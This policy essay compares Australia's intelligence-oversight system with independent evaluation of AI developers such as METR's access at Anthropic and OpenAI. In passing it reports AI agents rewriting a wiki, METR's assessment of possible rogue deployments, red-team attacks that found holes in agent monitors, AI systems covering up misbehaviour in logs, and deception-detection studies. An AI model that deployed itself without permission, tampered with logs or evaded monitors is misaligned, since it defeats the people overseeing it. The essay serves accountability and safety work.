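Complaints could be more useful against AI developers than against spies. People under surveillance usually don't know about it, but Hugging Face was in a position to know that somebody had broken into its systems, and the German wiki whose pages OpenAI's agents rewrote was in a position to know that they had been changed. Neither had a legal right to require an independent body to investigate what had happened inside OpenAI. A rule like Australia's would have given them that right, subject to its exceptions.

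It would also bring a lot of irrelevant mail. Besides the 64 complaints, the Inspector-General's office handled 30 about visas and citizenship and 358 other matters outside its jurisdiction. A body that took complaints about chatbots with hundreds of millions of users would get far more. It might have to accept complaints only from people with evidence that an AI agent had entered their systems or caused them serious harm, and refer everyone else to a consumer regulator.

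### The yearly programme of inspections

Most of the office's work consists of inspections, which need no trigger, so the number of formal inquiries is a poor measure of its activity. In 2022–23 it completed one inquiry and 89 inspections of six agencies: 28 at ASIO, 18 at ASIS, 17 at AGO, 16 at ASD, six at ONI and four at DIO. It completed no inquiries in 2020–21, and one inquiry and 74 inspections in 2024–25.

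The inspectors draw up a plan for each agency every year and revise it as new problems appear. They concentrate on the most intrusive powers, new capabilities and areas where they have found problems before, and give particular weight to effects on Australians. At ASIO in 2024–25, they looked at warrants, the handling of human sources, covert online operations and exchanges of information with foreign services, among other things. Of the 21 inspections they completed there, 19 raised no issue of legality or propriety.

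The agencies see the plan in advance, which lets them have the right people and files ready but also gives a dishonest agency time to hide problems. The risk is smaller where inspectors read records that accumulated over months, which are hard to rewrite convincingly, and greater where they want to see how people normally behave. The office can also inspect outside the plan when something specific comes up. Jessup says such an inspection may look much like an inquiry, and that the Inspector-General decides which to use.

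Inspectors also follow up problems they come across while looking at something else. One inspection at ASIO found nothing wrong with its orders for access to devices or its requests for help from telecommunications companies. But related papers showed that ASIO had not recorded everyone who used the authority of a particular warrant, although the law requires it to. The office made a legality finding and scheduled an inspection of those records for the following year. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had seven agreed questions, which might not have covered a discovery like this.

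A yearly programme would suit AI developers if the auditor could change it as freely as the Inspector-General can. A plan written in January could be out of date by March if the company had given a new agent access to its training systems. The Inspector-General's priorities would apply with few changes. An auditor could start with whatever went wrong last year, the newest internal tools and the agents with the widest permissions.

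The office could receive complaints and incident reports about its four added agencies from 4 June 2026, and planned inspections of them began on 1 July.

### Agencies that report themselves

Agencies report some breaches to the office themselves. Jessup says that no law generally requires this, and credits a culture of compliance that the inspectors' attention to detail may have helped to create. Agencies also have practical reasons to report a breach, since an inspector might find it later and an honest admission normally leads to advice or a recommendation, not a fine.

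ASIO made 30 of the 42 reports in 2024–25. The office agreed that 13 of these breached legislation, eight the minister's guidelines, two internal policy and one the rules on who may sign what. Four were not breaches, and the office was still assessing two at the end of the year. Many of the mistakes were mundane. In one case, ASIO raised a travel alert against a person who had the same name as its target but a different date of birth.

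ASIO also told the office it had failed to notify Australia Post of two authorisations to intercept mail. When it looked further back, it found ten such failures since 2014, the year the requirement began. ASIO never acted on any of the ten authorisations, so the practical harm was small. But some of the failures may have been up to a decade old, and neither ASIO nor inspectors had found them earlier, despite years of inspections. Self-reporting and inspection can miss the same failure, especially when nobody took a required step and so there was no record of it.

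The agency also has some control over what it reports and when. ASIO sets a reporting threshold, and incidents below it appear only in a periodic compliance report, which the Inspector-General also receives. The office's executives have paid particular attention to how long agencies take to get legal advice on their own incidents. An agency that takes six months to get this advice delays its report by six months, even if it conceals nothing.

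AI developers have less reason to report their own breaches. OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki incident until outsiders found it. A company that reports a breach may face a penalty, a lawsuit and bad publicity, while a rival that says nothing may avoid all three. Aviation has a similar problem, and since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers to address it. If a pilot reports an accidental violation within ten days, the aviation regulator will usually not impose a penalty, even if it learns of the violation by other means. A law on AI audits could offer developers similar protection for accidents they report promptly, and reserve large fines for those they hide.

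### Staff who come forward

The only formal inquiry the Inspector-General completed in 2024–25 began with a disclosure by a former official under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 (the PID Act). The Act lets current and former public officials report suspected wrongdoing in government. It protects those who follow its rules from criminal and civil liability for making a disclosure, and it makes retaliation an offence.

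Officials can make disclosures about the intelligence agencies to designated members of the Inspector-General's staff, who are cleared to hear secrets. They can do so anonymously and without mentioning the PID Act. The office must then decide whether the Inspector-General, the agency concerned or another suitable agency will investigate. An investigator under the PID Act cannot compel anyone to answer, but the Inspector-General can choose to investigate under the IGIS Act instead, which gives stronger powers.

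In 2024–25 the office kept one disclosure and sent four to intelligence agencies. It decided not to pass on another 20 matters, nine because they were personal grievances about work and seven because they were better suited to the ordinary complaints process. It also finished two older investigations into the same agency, each of which had taken at least a year, and found seven instances of maladministration in total.

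Sending a disclosure back to an intelligence agency has a drawback, since the person who made it may have gone to the Inspector-General because they distrusted the agency. A 2023 amendment helps by letting people complain to the Inspector-General if an agency investigates their disclosure badly. Previously, such a complaint had to qualify as a question of propriety.

Jessup, as Inspector-General, described three remaining problems with the PID Act:

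- The same letter can be both a complaint under one act and a disclosure under the other, and each act imposes its own duty to investigate.
- When the Inspector-General investigates, the PID Act does not clearly say who in the agency should get the report. It has no special rule for a case in which the agency's head is the person accused.
- It is unsettled whether an inquiry that began as a disclosure should apply the IGIS Act's standard of propriety or the PID Act's own definition of wrongdoing.

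These technical legal problems can leave a person who comes forward waiting months while officials work out which act applies. A similar scheme for AI could avoid them by giving staff one reporting route with one standard, and by naming who receives reports about the chief executive.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *PID Biannual Report July December 2025* gives parliament details of the disclosures each agency received, so the public has some idea of how often officials use the scheme.

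### Witness K

The hardest case for this system began before the PID Act existed and involves a former ASIS officer whom courts and the press call "Witness K". Timor-Leste alleges that ASIS bugged its government's offices in 2004, during negotiations with Australia over oil and gas under the Timor Sea. Australia has neither confirmed nor denied this.

K complained to the Inspector-General around 2008 and received permission to consult an approved lawyer, Bernard Collaery. Published accounts differ on whether the complaint was about the bugging or about K's treatment at work. In 2013 Timor-Leste began an arbitration in The Hague to have the resulting treaty set aside, and K was to give evidence. That December ASIO searched Collaery's office and K's home, and the government cancelled K's passport. In March 2014 the International Court of Justice ordered Australia to keep the seized documents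 sealed and not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

Prosecutors charged both men in 2018 with conspiring to reveal ASIS information. K pleaded guilty and received a three-month suspended sentence in June 2021. A new Attorney-General, Mark Dreyfus, ended the case against Collaery in July 2022.

If K complained only about work, we can learn little from the case about how the office deals with allegations of serious wrongdoing. If K complained about the bugging, the case shows the limits of the office's role. An operation abroad that a minister had approved might pass the legal test even if an officer strongly objected to it, and the office mostly cannot examine the minister's decision. Any report would have gone to the minister in charge of ASIS. Timor-Leste's officials could not have complained about ASIS because they were foreigners.

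The PID Act would probably not have protected K's evidence either. It does not allow officials to disclose intelligence information publicly, even in an emergency. It also excludes what an intelligence agency does in the proper performance of its functions, and ministerial decisions that an official merely disagrees with. An officer in K's position could now make a protected disclosure to the Inspector-General, but would still risk prosecution for testifying in The Hague.

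There are good reasons not to let individual intelligence officers decide on their own which secrets to publish. But a confidential route for disclosures works only if staff believe that using it can get results. Staff who think it can't will either give up or break the law.

### METR's pilot with four developers

AI companies have no Inspector-General, so outside reviews of them start when a company invites a review or accepts a proposal for one. The broadest review so far took place before the autumn's pledges. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this review, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whose assessment period ran from 16 February to 16 March.

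METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge or permission). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

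METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, asking what harm the agents could do, whether they might try, and whether they would succeed against the company's safeguards. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

The pilot usefully resembled an inspection in that METR assessed each company as a whole, without waiting for it to release a model, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

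Afterwards METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, an improvement on earlier agreements that required METR to submit some reports for approval. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

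A company could also withdraw from METR's pilot for any reason until it approved the use of its information, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. Suppose five companies join such a pilot and one drops out after reading an alarming private report. The public would see four names and a moderately reassuring conclusion, without knowing that the worst case was missing. There is no indication that this happened in METR's pilot, but the pilot's rules would have hidden such a withdrawal.

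A preliminary inquiry by the Inspector-General also relies on cooperation, but an agency that stops cooperating may face a full inquiry. A company that left METR's pilot would have faced no consequences. METR could have discouraged companies from leaving by announcing the participants at the start, though some of the four might then have declined to join.

METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this influenced both the silent exit and how hard it resisted redactions. It also avoided inviting obvious comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment.

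Any careful auditor drops weak claims, so this is less damning than it may sound. But METR might not have dropped an equally weak claim that made a company look good, because no company would have complained about it. METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, which seems right.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator who can examine only what the company agrees to show depends heavily on employees who know what else to examine. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026) reported OpenAI's account that three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the three belonged to the safety team and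 had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation.

OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, which it cannot do if each employee decides whom to trust with them. A well-meaning outside group may still have insecure computers. Most companies would dismiss an employee who passed on confidential files carelessly or for personal gain.

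The case for the researchers depends on what they shared and why. If they shared evidence of a danger that OpenAI was playing down, they did roughly what an Australian official may lawfully do by going to the Inspector-General. OpenAI also both made the accusation and acted on it. An Australian official who suffered reprisals for a disclosure could seek compensation from a court, which would independently examine the reasons for the employer's actions.

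In either case, the timing will have made other employees more cautious. News of the dismissals came less than three weeks after Amodei and Altman pledged to let evaluators in. Staff were about to work alongside outsiders whose job was to ask them questions, and had just seen colleagues dismissed over what they allegedly told an outsider.

### What protects staff at AI companies

American employers can generally dismiss people at will, so an employee who speaks out needs the protection of a specific law. For most staff at frontier developers, the closest one is California's SB 53. It protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a report contributed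 to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and brief their directors on such reports every quarter. From 2027 the state's Attorney General will publish anonymised summaries of the reports the government receives, a little like the Ombudsman's figures in Australia.

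This protection has two large gaps. It covers reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities, and to managers or colleagues with the power to investigate, but not reports to a private evaluator such as METR. The danger also has to be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A researcher who knew that agents had taken over a wiki and that the company was keeping quiet might not qualify, unless keeping quiet violated the company's published framework or another of the law's requirements.

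Federal trade secret law is similarly limited. Since 2016 it has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This does not cover disclosures to evaluators, who are neither officials nor lawyers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley proposed a federal law that would protect AI workers, including contractors, who report security weaknesses and other dangers, but it too is designed for reports to officials, Congress and the employer.

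European staff have somewhat broader rights. Since August 2026 the EU's general whistleblowing directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects people who report to the authorities and, in limited cases, those who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after an outcry. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for an anonymous way to raise concerns with their company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

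Embedded evaluators could be that organisation. Anthropic says that its evaluators speak directly to employees, but an employee would want more than a general statement before volunteering a confidential file. A law could name accredited evaluators as lawful recipients, as the PID Act does with the Inspector-General's staff, and require them to protect the information they receive. Until then, a developer could include the same terms in its employment contracts and its agreements with evaluators.

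The evaluator must also be free to act on what it hears. If an OpenAI engineer told Apollo's team over lunch about a stolen password and a missing security log, neither of which concerns how the models behave, Apollo might need OpenAI's permission to investigate.

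## Access to records, people and systems, and keeping them secret

The Inspector-General could follow up a remark like that without ASIO's permission. The IGIS Act gives the office access rights for routine inspections and stronger ones for formal inquiries, and an agency cannot negotiate weaker rights in either case.

### Two levels of access

During an inspection, the Inspector-General has a right to "full and free access" to the agency's information, documents and other property at all reasonable times. Inspectors may copy what they read, and the agency's head must provide all reasonable facilities and assistance. Under the Act, as compiled by the Office of Parliamentary Counsel in 2023, the Inspector-General consults the agency's head about when to inspect, but the head cannot bar access to any file. The main exception is that inspectors may enter ASIS's premises in other countries only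 under arrangements with the head of ASIS, because an unexpected visitor could expose a secret office.

Inspectors can also watch some events as they happen. ASIO can obtain warrants that make people answer its questions, and once the Inspector-General has notified ASIO's head, they may enter the place where someone is being questioned. An AI auditor with a similar right could sit in on the meeting where executives decide whether to release a model.

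The inspection rules set no penalty for an agency that refuses, but the Inspector-General could respond by opening an inquiry. IGIS's *Inquiries* likens the powers available in an inquiry to those of a royal commission. The Inspector-General can take possession of documents, keep them as long as the inquiry needs them, and question witnesses under oath. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a witness who refused to answer meant to break the law, though a reasonable excuse is a defence. Because the hearing counts as a judicial proceeding, false testimony carries up to five years in prison, compared with six months for a refusal.

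### Witnesses caught between two laws

An ASIS officer who reveals the agency's operations without authority can be imprisoned for up to ten years under the statute that governs ASIS. But if the Inspector-General orders the officer to answer questions about an operation, staying silent is an offence under the IGIS Act. Under that Act, the duty to answer takes priority, and the officer cannot be penalised under Commonwealth or territory law merely for answering.

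The officer may also have done something illegal, such as entering a house without a warrant, and must admit it if asked. Prosecutors can use the admission against the officer only in a case about false evidence, obstruction or refusal to cooperate. The Act doesn't extend this protection to other evidence that police might find by following up the admission, so a careful lawyer would still worry. People who volunteer information to the office get similar protection.

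The arrangement suits an overseer who mainly wants to know what happened, because it gives a guilty officer less reason to lie. It also makes it less likely that the Inspector-General's inquiry will lead to a conviction.

Engineers at AI companies have signed confidentiality agreements, but their employer can permit them to talk to evaluators and can withdraw that permission at any time. Nobody can make them talk, and lying to an evaluator is not perjury. They probably fear losing their jobs more than prosecution. A developer could borrow the Australian idea by promising not to discipline staff over anything they tell an evaluator unless it is a lie. An engineer who had switched off a monitor to meet a deadline would then have less reason to hide it.

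### Clearances, secure rooms and secrecy offences

The Inspector-General's staff accept heavy restrictions in exchange for this access. They need a top-level security clearance, which involves officials looking into their finances, relationships and foreign contacts. Under the Act, anyone the Inspector-General hires from outside for a single inquiry needs a clearance at least as high as those of ASIS's own staff, and must have it renewed as often, unless the responsible minister agrees otherwise.

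In 2023 parliament moved the job of issuing the highest clearances from the Defence Department to ASIO. Some of the people who inspect ASIO may therefore come to depend on it for permission to inspect it. The law gives people some rights to have a refusal reviewed, but the South African case shows how much losing a clearance can harm an overseer while the review goes on.

Government security rules confine top secret files to specially protected rooms. If the Inspector-General wants to examine, copy or take away classified material, the Act also requires the office to arrange protection for it, considering any advice from the head of the agency it came from. The head of ASD, for example, can recommend a better safe but cannot refuse access because the office lacks one.

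A current or former official of the office who discloses what they learned there, or uses it outside their duties, can go to prison for two years. The Inspector-General can authorise an exception to protect someone's safety. In most cases, courts cannot make officials hand over the office's documents or say what they know.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators use

In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report by Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR some existing internal documents, answered questions in writing and arranged interviews with key employees. METR could ask for more, but it had to know what to ask for.

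A year later, six METR staff had desks and company computers at Anthropic. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team. This is a big change because people who can search a company's systems can find documents that its staff did not think to hand over or hoped to withhold.

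OpenAI decides what each assessor needs and grants access to that. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for three of the four:

| Assessor | What it can use | How OpenAI limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Released and unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data, test results, records of interventions in training, behaviour that monitors flagged, researchers who can explain it, and computing power for its own tests | To "selected" models and "relevant" data, in the first of two stages |
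| METR | Saved versions of one model, samples of what it did in training and testing, and records from the monitors | To OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | To work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

At OpenAI, METR may set its own priorities, but only within that training run. Apollo's subject is broader, and one of the claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their developers' control during internal use. Apollo could find such an attempt only if OpenAI's selection included the records of it, and the people making the selection might not know which records those were.

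OpenAI's general list of what assessors may receive includes source code, technical documentation and discussions with staff, but doesn't mention internal messages or records of executives' decisions. An employee can normally read a lot of internal chat, so METR's access at Anthropic presumably includes some of it, though probably not the directors' emails or the lawyers' advice. Messages matter because they show what people knew. If a manager told engineers to ignore a safety review, the model's saved versions would not show it. The Inspector-General could demand the messages and question the manager under oath. Apollo can talk to researchers, but it may publish what they say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way.

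Wide access doesn't always produce a clear answer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic would not let METR publish a good deal of the evidence it saw, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain about it.

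### Experiments as well as files

An inspector can compare an ASIO file with the law because it records what officers did and why. An AI developer's files record what its staff believe about a model. Nobody wrote the model's behaviour line by line, so the staff learn what it does by testing it. They may have missed something, and an auditor could not discover it from the files alone.

In March 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee finished a three-week attempt to defeat part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor and contain its internal AI agents. In October, METR reported a similar three-week attack on OpenAI's monitors by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Two people working for three weeks is a small effort by either company's standards, which suggests there was more to find.

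Records can also be misleading because an AI agent has tampered with them. METR warned in October that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect their logging tools as carefully as any other critical security system. Intelligence inspectors may suspect an officer of altering a record, but they do not yet have to suspect that the software they are inspecting has done so.

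Testing for rare behaviour takes a lot of computing power. If an agent disables its monitor in one out of every 1,000 runs, an auditor who watches 200 independent runs has only about an 18 percent chance of seeing it happen at least once. For a 95 percent chance, the auditor needs about 3,000 runs. If each run is a long task that costs $20, the auditor would spend $60,000 to test for one kind of misbehaviour in one version of a model, and the developer may produce a new version within a week.

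Goyal and colleagues tried to measure how an auditor's needs vary with the task, using a small neural network called a probe to stand in for the auditor. They give the probe information from a target model and train it to estimate something they already know, such as whether the model's answer was a lie. They vary three resources: how far into the target model the probe has access, how many queries it gets, and how large it is, which represents computing power.

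At the lowest level of access, the probe uses only the model's answer. The next level provides the numerical scores behind the answer. Higher levels provide the activity in the model's hidden layers, which are the intermediate steps of its calculation, starting with the step nearest the answer and working backwards. For every combination of resources, Goyal and colleagues kept the best result from any of their probe designs. They could then look for combinations that gave equally good results. If a probe with little access and many queries did as well as one with a lot of access and few queries, an auditor could trade one resource for the other.

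| Audit task | Models audited | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries and a larger probe |
| Catching a developer who reports the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Access to hidden layers, especially early ones |
| Detecting lies | Four language models, with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Access to a first hidden layer; queries and probe size helped modestly |

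The fairness result makes sense because fairness, as they define it, is a difference between two averages. If a bank's model approves 60 percent of applicants from one group and 45 percent from another, the gap is 15 points. An auditor who tested the model on 50 applicants from each group would typically misjudge that gap by about ten points. With 5,000 from each, the error would fall to about one point, and looking inside the model would add little. A dishonest developer, however, fakes the outputs themselves, so collecting more of them doesn't help much.

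When the researchers tested probes on kinds of lies missing from the probes' training data, more access did not always improve the results, but larger probes still did. Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier exercise in which a team with access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only send the model queries did not.

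METR couldn't use these experiments to work out how many queries to demand from OpenAI in place of access to a hidden layer. Most of the audited models were tiny, and none was at the frontier. The researchers also had thousands of examples with known answers, whereas an auditor looking for a scheming model may not have a single confirmed case to learn from. The study didn't cover logs, documents or interviews. But anybody drafting a contract or a law can still take a general lesson from it, that auditors' access should depend on the question they are trying to answer. Outsiders could probably check a chatbot for bias with enough queries, but they would want to see inside a model to check it for deception.

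Auditors also need expertise. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong, for example when a model pretends to share its trainers' aims. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

The IGIS Act gives inspectors an express right to examine and copy information and documents, but not to run experiments. A model that belonged to ASD might count as the agency's "other property", to which inspectors have full and free access, and "all reasonable facilities and assistance" might include some time on ASD's computers. A law on AI audits should expressly allow auditors to run models, alter copies of them and use a stated amount of the developer's computing power.

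### State secrets and company secrets

Classified material belongs to the state, which decides who may see it. An inspector who reads both ASIO and ASIS files is not carrying secrets between competitors, because the same government owns both sets of files. The Inspector-General still limits how far secrets spread. For example, when an inquiry covers several agencies, the office can remove material that concerns only the other agencies from each agency's copy of the report.

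A trade secret is valuable because rivals do not have it. American law protects it only if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential, so a company that lets outsiders in carelessly could lose its legal protection as well as the secret. Security clearances offer little protection here, because they are meant to identify people who might betray their country or whom a foreign power could blackmail. An evaluator could pass every check, spend a year inside Anthropic and then take a job at OpenAI without anyone thinking them disloyal.

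The evaluator could reveal valuable secrets without taking any files. If a company has spent $50 million on a training method that failed, anyone who knows this can save a rival the same $50 million with one sentence. They might also do so unintentionally, by looking doubtful when the method comes up in a meeting.

The distinction isn't perfect. A list of ways to get past a developer's safeguards is dangerous mainly because criminals or hostile governments might use it, which makes it more like a state secret. A foreign intelligence service might also want the training methods. Precautions against spies would suit both cases, but they do little to stop an evaluator from taking secrets to a new job.

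A company also cannot simply withhold its commercial secrets and show auditors the safety material. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites a person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies, who said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic is an example. How much AI speeds up a company's research is one of the main things the public needs to know about the danger, but competitors would also like to know it. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. An independent auditor's access to such evidence is more important when outsiders cannot read it.

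### Watching the evaluators

Reuters reported in October 2026 that the companies were worried about embedded staff taking proprietary information to rivals. One precaution under discussion was to have company employees observe the evaluators as they worked. Another was to stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Observation would probably deter some leaks, but it would damage the audit. Few engineers would tell METR about a cover-up with a colleague from the security team in the room. The company would also learn what the evaluators were investigating and could prepare its answers. The Act requires the Inspector-General to hold inquiries in private, so an agency has no right to sit in on its officers' evidence. It would be less intrusive to log which files evaluators open and let a third party examine the log if a leak occurs.

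The ban on working at two companies is more reasonable if it applies to individuals rather than whole organisations. The Inspector-General's staff already specialise in particular agencies, and accounting firms routinely use separate teams for competing clients. If the ban applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. The public would lose the comparisons that only an evaluator with several clients can make, and METR could not repeat its pilot with four rival developers.

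METR relies on its own rules to keep such secrets apart. *How We Protect Confidential Information*, published in February 2026, describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. METR says it gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating the model see its output. These researchers avoid naming the developer even among themselves. For each evaluation, METR makes a private copy of its testing software that only the people on that project can open.

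The rules also cover ordinary carelessness. A meeting title displayed on the screen outside the room can give away a secret. Saying that METR lacks access to one model can reveal which others it has, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal what the bettor knows. New staff have to practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses.

METR takes impressive care for a small nonprofit. Much of this care guards against accidents, though METR also checks the backgrounds of new staff and limits what any one of them can see. Researchers who leave will still remember what they saw. METR has passed a recognised security audit, SOC 2 Type I, which examines whether an organisation's controls are well designed on a given date, not whether they work over several months.

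### Several companies' secrets in one place

An evaluator entrusted with the secrets of four developers is an attractive target for thieves, who could steal them all by breaking into one nonprofit instead of four well-defended companies.

In 2026, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to AI models and used it for three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. They used credits worth about $600,000, which a developer had given METR for free. The key worked only for models that were already public. In May, attackers also probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, and it described both publicly in August.

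In the first incident, the attackers mostly stole computing time. But they had three weeks, and a key to an unreleased model would have been much more useful to them. METR is one of the richer evaluators, having raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Smaller organisations will find it harder to pay for good security.

The danger would remain if the audits moved into government. In 2016 hackers broke into the system that American companies use to file documents with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. They stole unpublished earnings announcements, and traders profited from them. The regulator was a target because so many companies had to send it their secrets.

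The best defence against leaks is for an auditor to hold as little as possible. METR's staff use Anthropic's computers, so they can read a file without taking it away, and the Illinois law will let developers insist on something similar. But the company then controls the evidence. An evaluator who suspected tampering after leaving the building could only ask the company for another look, whereas an Inspector-General can take the documents.

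Cryptographic fingerprints could help an auditor detect whether a company has altered its logs. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The auditor could take away the fingerprints of 10,000 log files without learning what the logs contain. If the company later produced an altered log, its fingerprint would not match the one the auditor took. The company could still delete logs, so the law would also need to require it to keep the originals.

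### Which Australian safeguards would help

The rule on protecting classified files would transfer well to AI audits. A developer should be able to advise an auditor on how to store the developer's information, and the auditor should have to consider the advice, but the developer should not be able to block access by declaring every arrangement inadequate.

The protection from courts would be even more valuable in the AI industry than in Canberra. AI companies sue each other, and one could ask an American court to order an evaluator to hand over what it knows about the other. Judges can keep such evidence confidential, but developers would share more if a statute kept the auditor's files out of their rivals' lawsuits altogether.

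The secrecy offence would help in part, mainly because it covers using information as well as disclosing it, and continues to apply after somebody leaves. It would therefore cover an evaluator who joins a rival and quietly avoids the $50 million mistake. Theft of trade secrets is already a federal crime in America, with a maximum of ten years in prison, so the Australian penalty of two years would add little deterrence. Detection is the harder problem, because investigators could not have traced an idea the way they traced about 14,000 files downloaded by the engineer Anthony Levandowski, who left Google's self-driving car project in 2016.

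Clearances would help least with the companies' main worry. They would make it harder for a foreign intelligence service to place somebody inside an evaluator, which is a good reason to require them for people who handle model weights or details of how to defeat safeguards. But clearances can take many months, longer than Transluce's whole assessment, and Australia normally grants them only to its own citizens. AI safety researchers come from all over the world, so a similar rule in the United States would exclude many of the best candidates.

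The IGIS Act has no rule about staff who leave for a competitor, because the agencies have no commercial competitors. Contracts cannot easily fill the gap, since California, where Anthropic, OpenAI and METR are all based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a rival. Banking law offers a partial model. A senior examiner at an American bank regulator generally has to wait a year before working for a bank they recently supervised. The rule is meant to prevent favouritism, so the examiner can still join a competing bank. A law for AI would have to apply the wait to jobs at every frontier developer, at least for evaluators who had seen the most sensitive material. A year's wait would also make evaluation jobs less attractive to people the developers want to hire, so evaluation organisations would probably have to pay them more.

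## Reporting to ministers, parliament and the public

In Australia, the minister in charge of an intelligence agency can read almost everything the Inspector-General concludes after an inquiry, while the public gets an outline. Embedded evaluators at AI companies write mainly for the public, after the company has removed whatever its agreement with them allows it to remove.

### From the draft to the minister's copy

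Suppose a man complains that ASIO officers questioned his employer about him for no good reason and that he lost his job as a result. The Inspector-General opens a full inquiry and finds that the officers ignored the Attorney-General's guidelines. Before reporting this, the Inspector-General must give ASIO's head a reasonable chance to respond, in person or in writing. If the report will criticise individual officers, the Inspector-General must give them the same chance, unless doing so would harm security, defence or foreign relations.

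The Inspector-General sends ASIO's head a draft report with conclusions and recommendations. Under the IGIS Act (2023 compilation), the final report must include any relevant comments the head makes within a reasonable time. ASIO can therefore tell the minister why it thinks the Inspector-General is wrong, but it cannot delete the criticism. If the inquiry concerns the head personally, the Inspector-General can send the draft to the responsible minister instead. For AGO and DIO, the draft can go to the top official in the Defence Department.

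The final report must give reasons. If the Inspector-General thinks the man should receive compensation for losing his job, the report must recommend it. ASIO's head and the responsible minister get a copy. The prime minister and the Attorney-General can ask for one, and the Inspector-General may send them one unprompted. The minister's copy leaves out tax information and may leave out matters that concern only other agencies, but ASIO has no right to remove anything from it. If ASIO's head decides to act on the report, they must tell the Inspector-General what they have done or intend to do.

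Ministers get less detail about inspections than about inquiries, even though inspections are far more common. The Act allows the Inspector-General to report on an inspection but does not require it. In practice, according to Jessup, the agency's head gets a report at the end of each inspection, and the minister gets a summary every six months. That is probably as much as a busy minister wants, but it means the full account of a routine problem usually goes no higher than the agency.

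### What the complainant and the public learn

The man who lost his job gets a written response instead of the report, and the Inspector-General can withhold even that if sending it would harm security, defence or foreign relations. Before the response goes out, ASIO's head and the Inspector-General must agree that its wording will not prejudice those interests, law enforcement operations, personal privacy, confidential commercial information or a fair trial.

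This gives ASIO something close to a developer's right to redact, because the Inspector-General cannot send the response until its head agrees. But the head may object only on the listed grounds, and the minister has both the full report and a copy of the response, so the minister can see what ASIO did not want the man to know.

The public learns about the Inspector-General's work mainly from the annual report. It must include the Inspector-General's comments on the year's inspections, the number and kinds of complaints, and a summary of what the agencies did in response to complaints and recommendations. The Attorney-General presents the report to both houses of parliament, but may first make any deletions they consider necessary to protect security, defence, foreign relations, law enforcement operations or people's privacy.

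Embarrassment and commercial confidentiality are not permitted reasons. But the Attorney-General decides what the permitted reasons cover, and "relations with other countries" could cover much of what ASIS does.

The Leader of the Opposition also gets the annual report, and must keep secret any part that the Attorney-General does not present to parliament. If an Attorney-General deleted a page to hide a scandal, the Leader of the Opposition would know. They could not say so publicly, but they could object in private and might be prime minister after the next election. This gives the Attorney-General a reason to be careful about what to delete.

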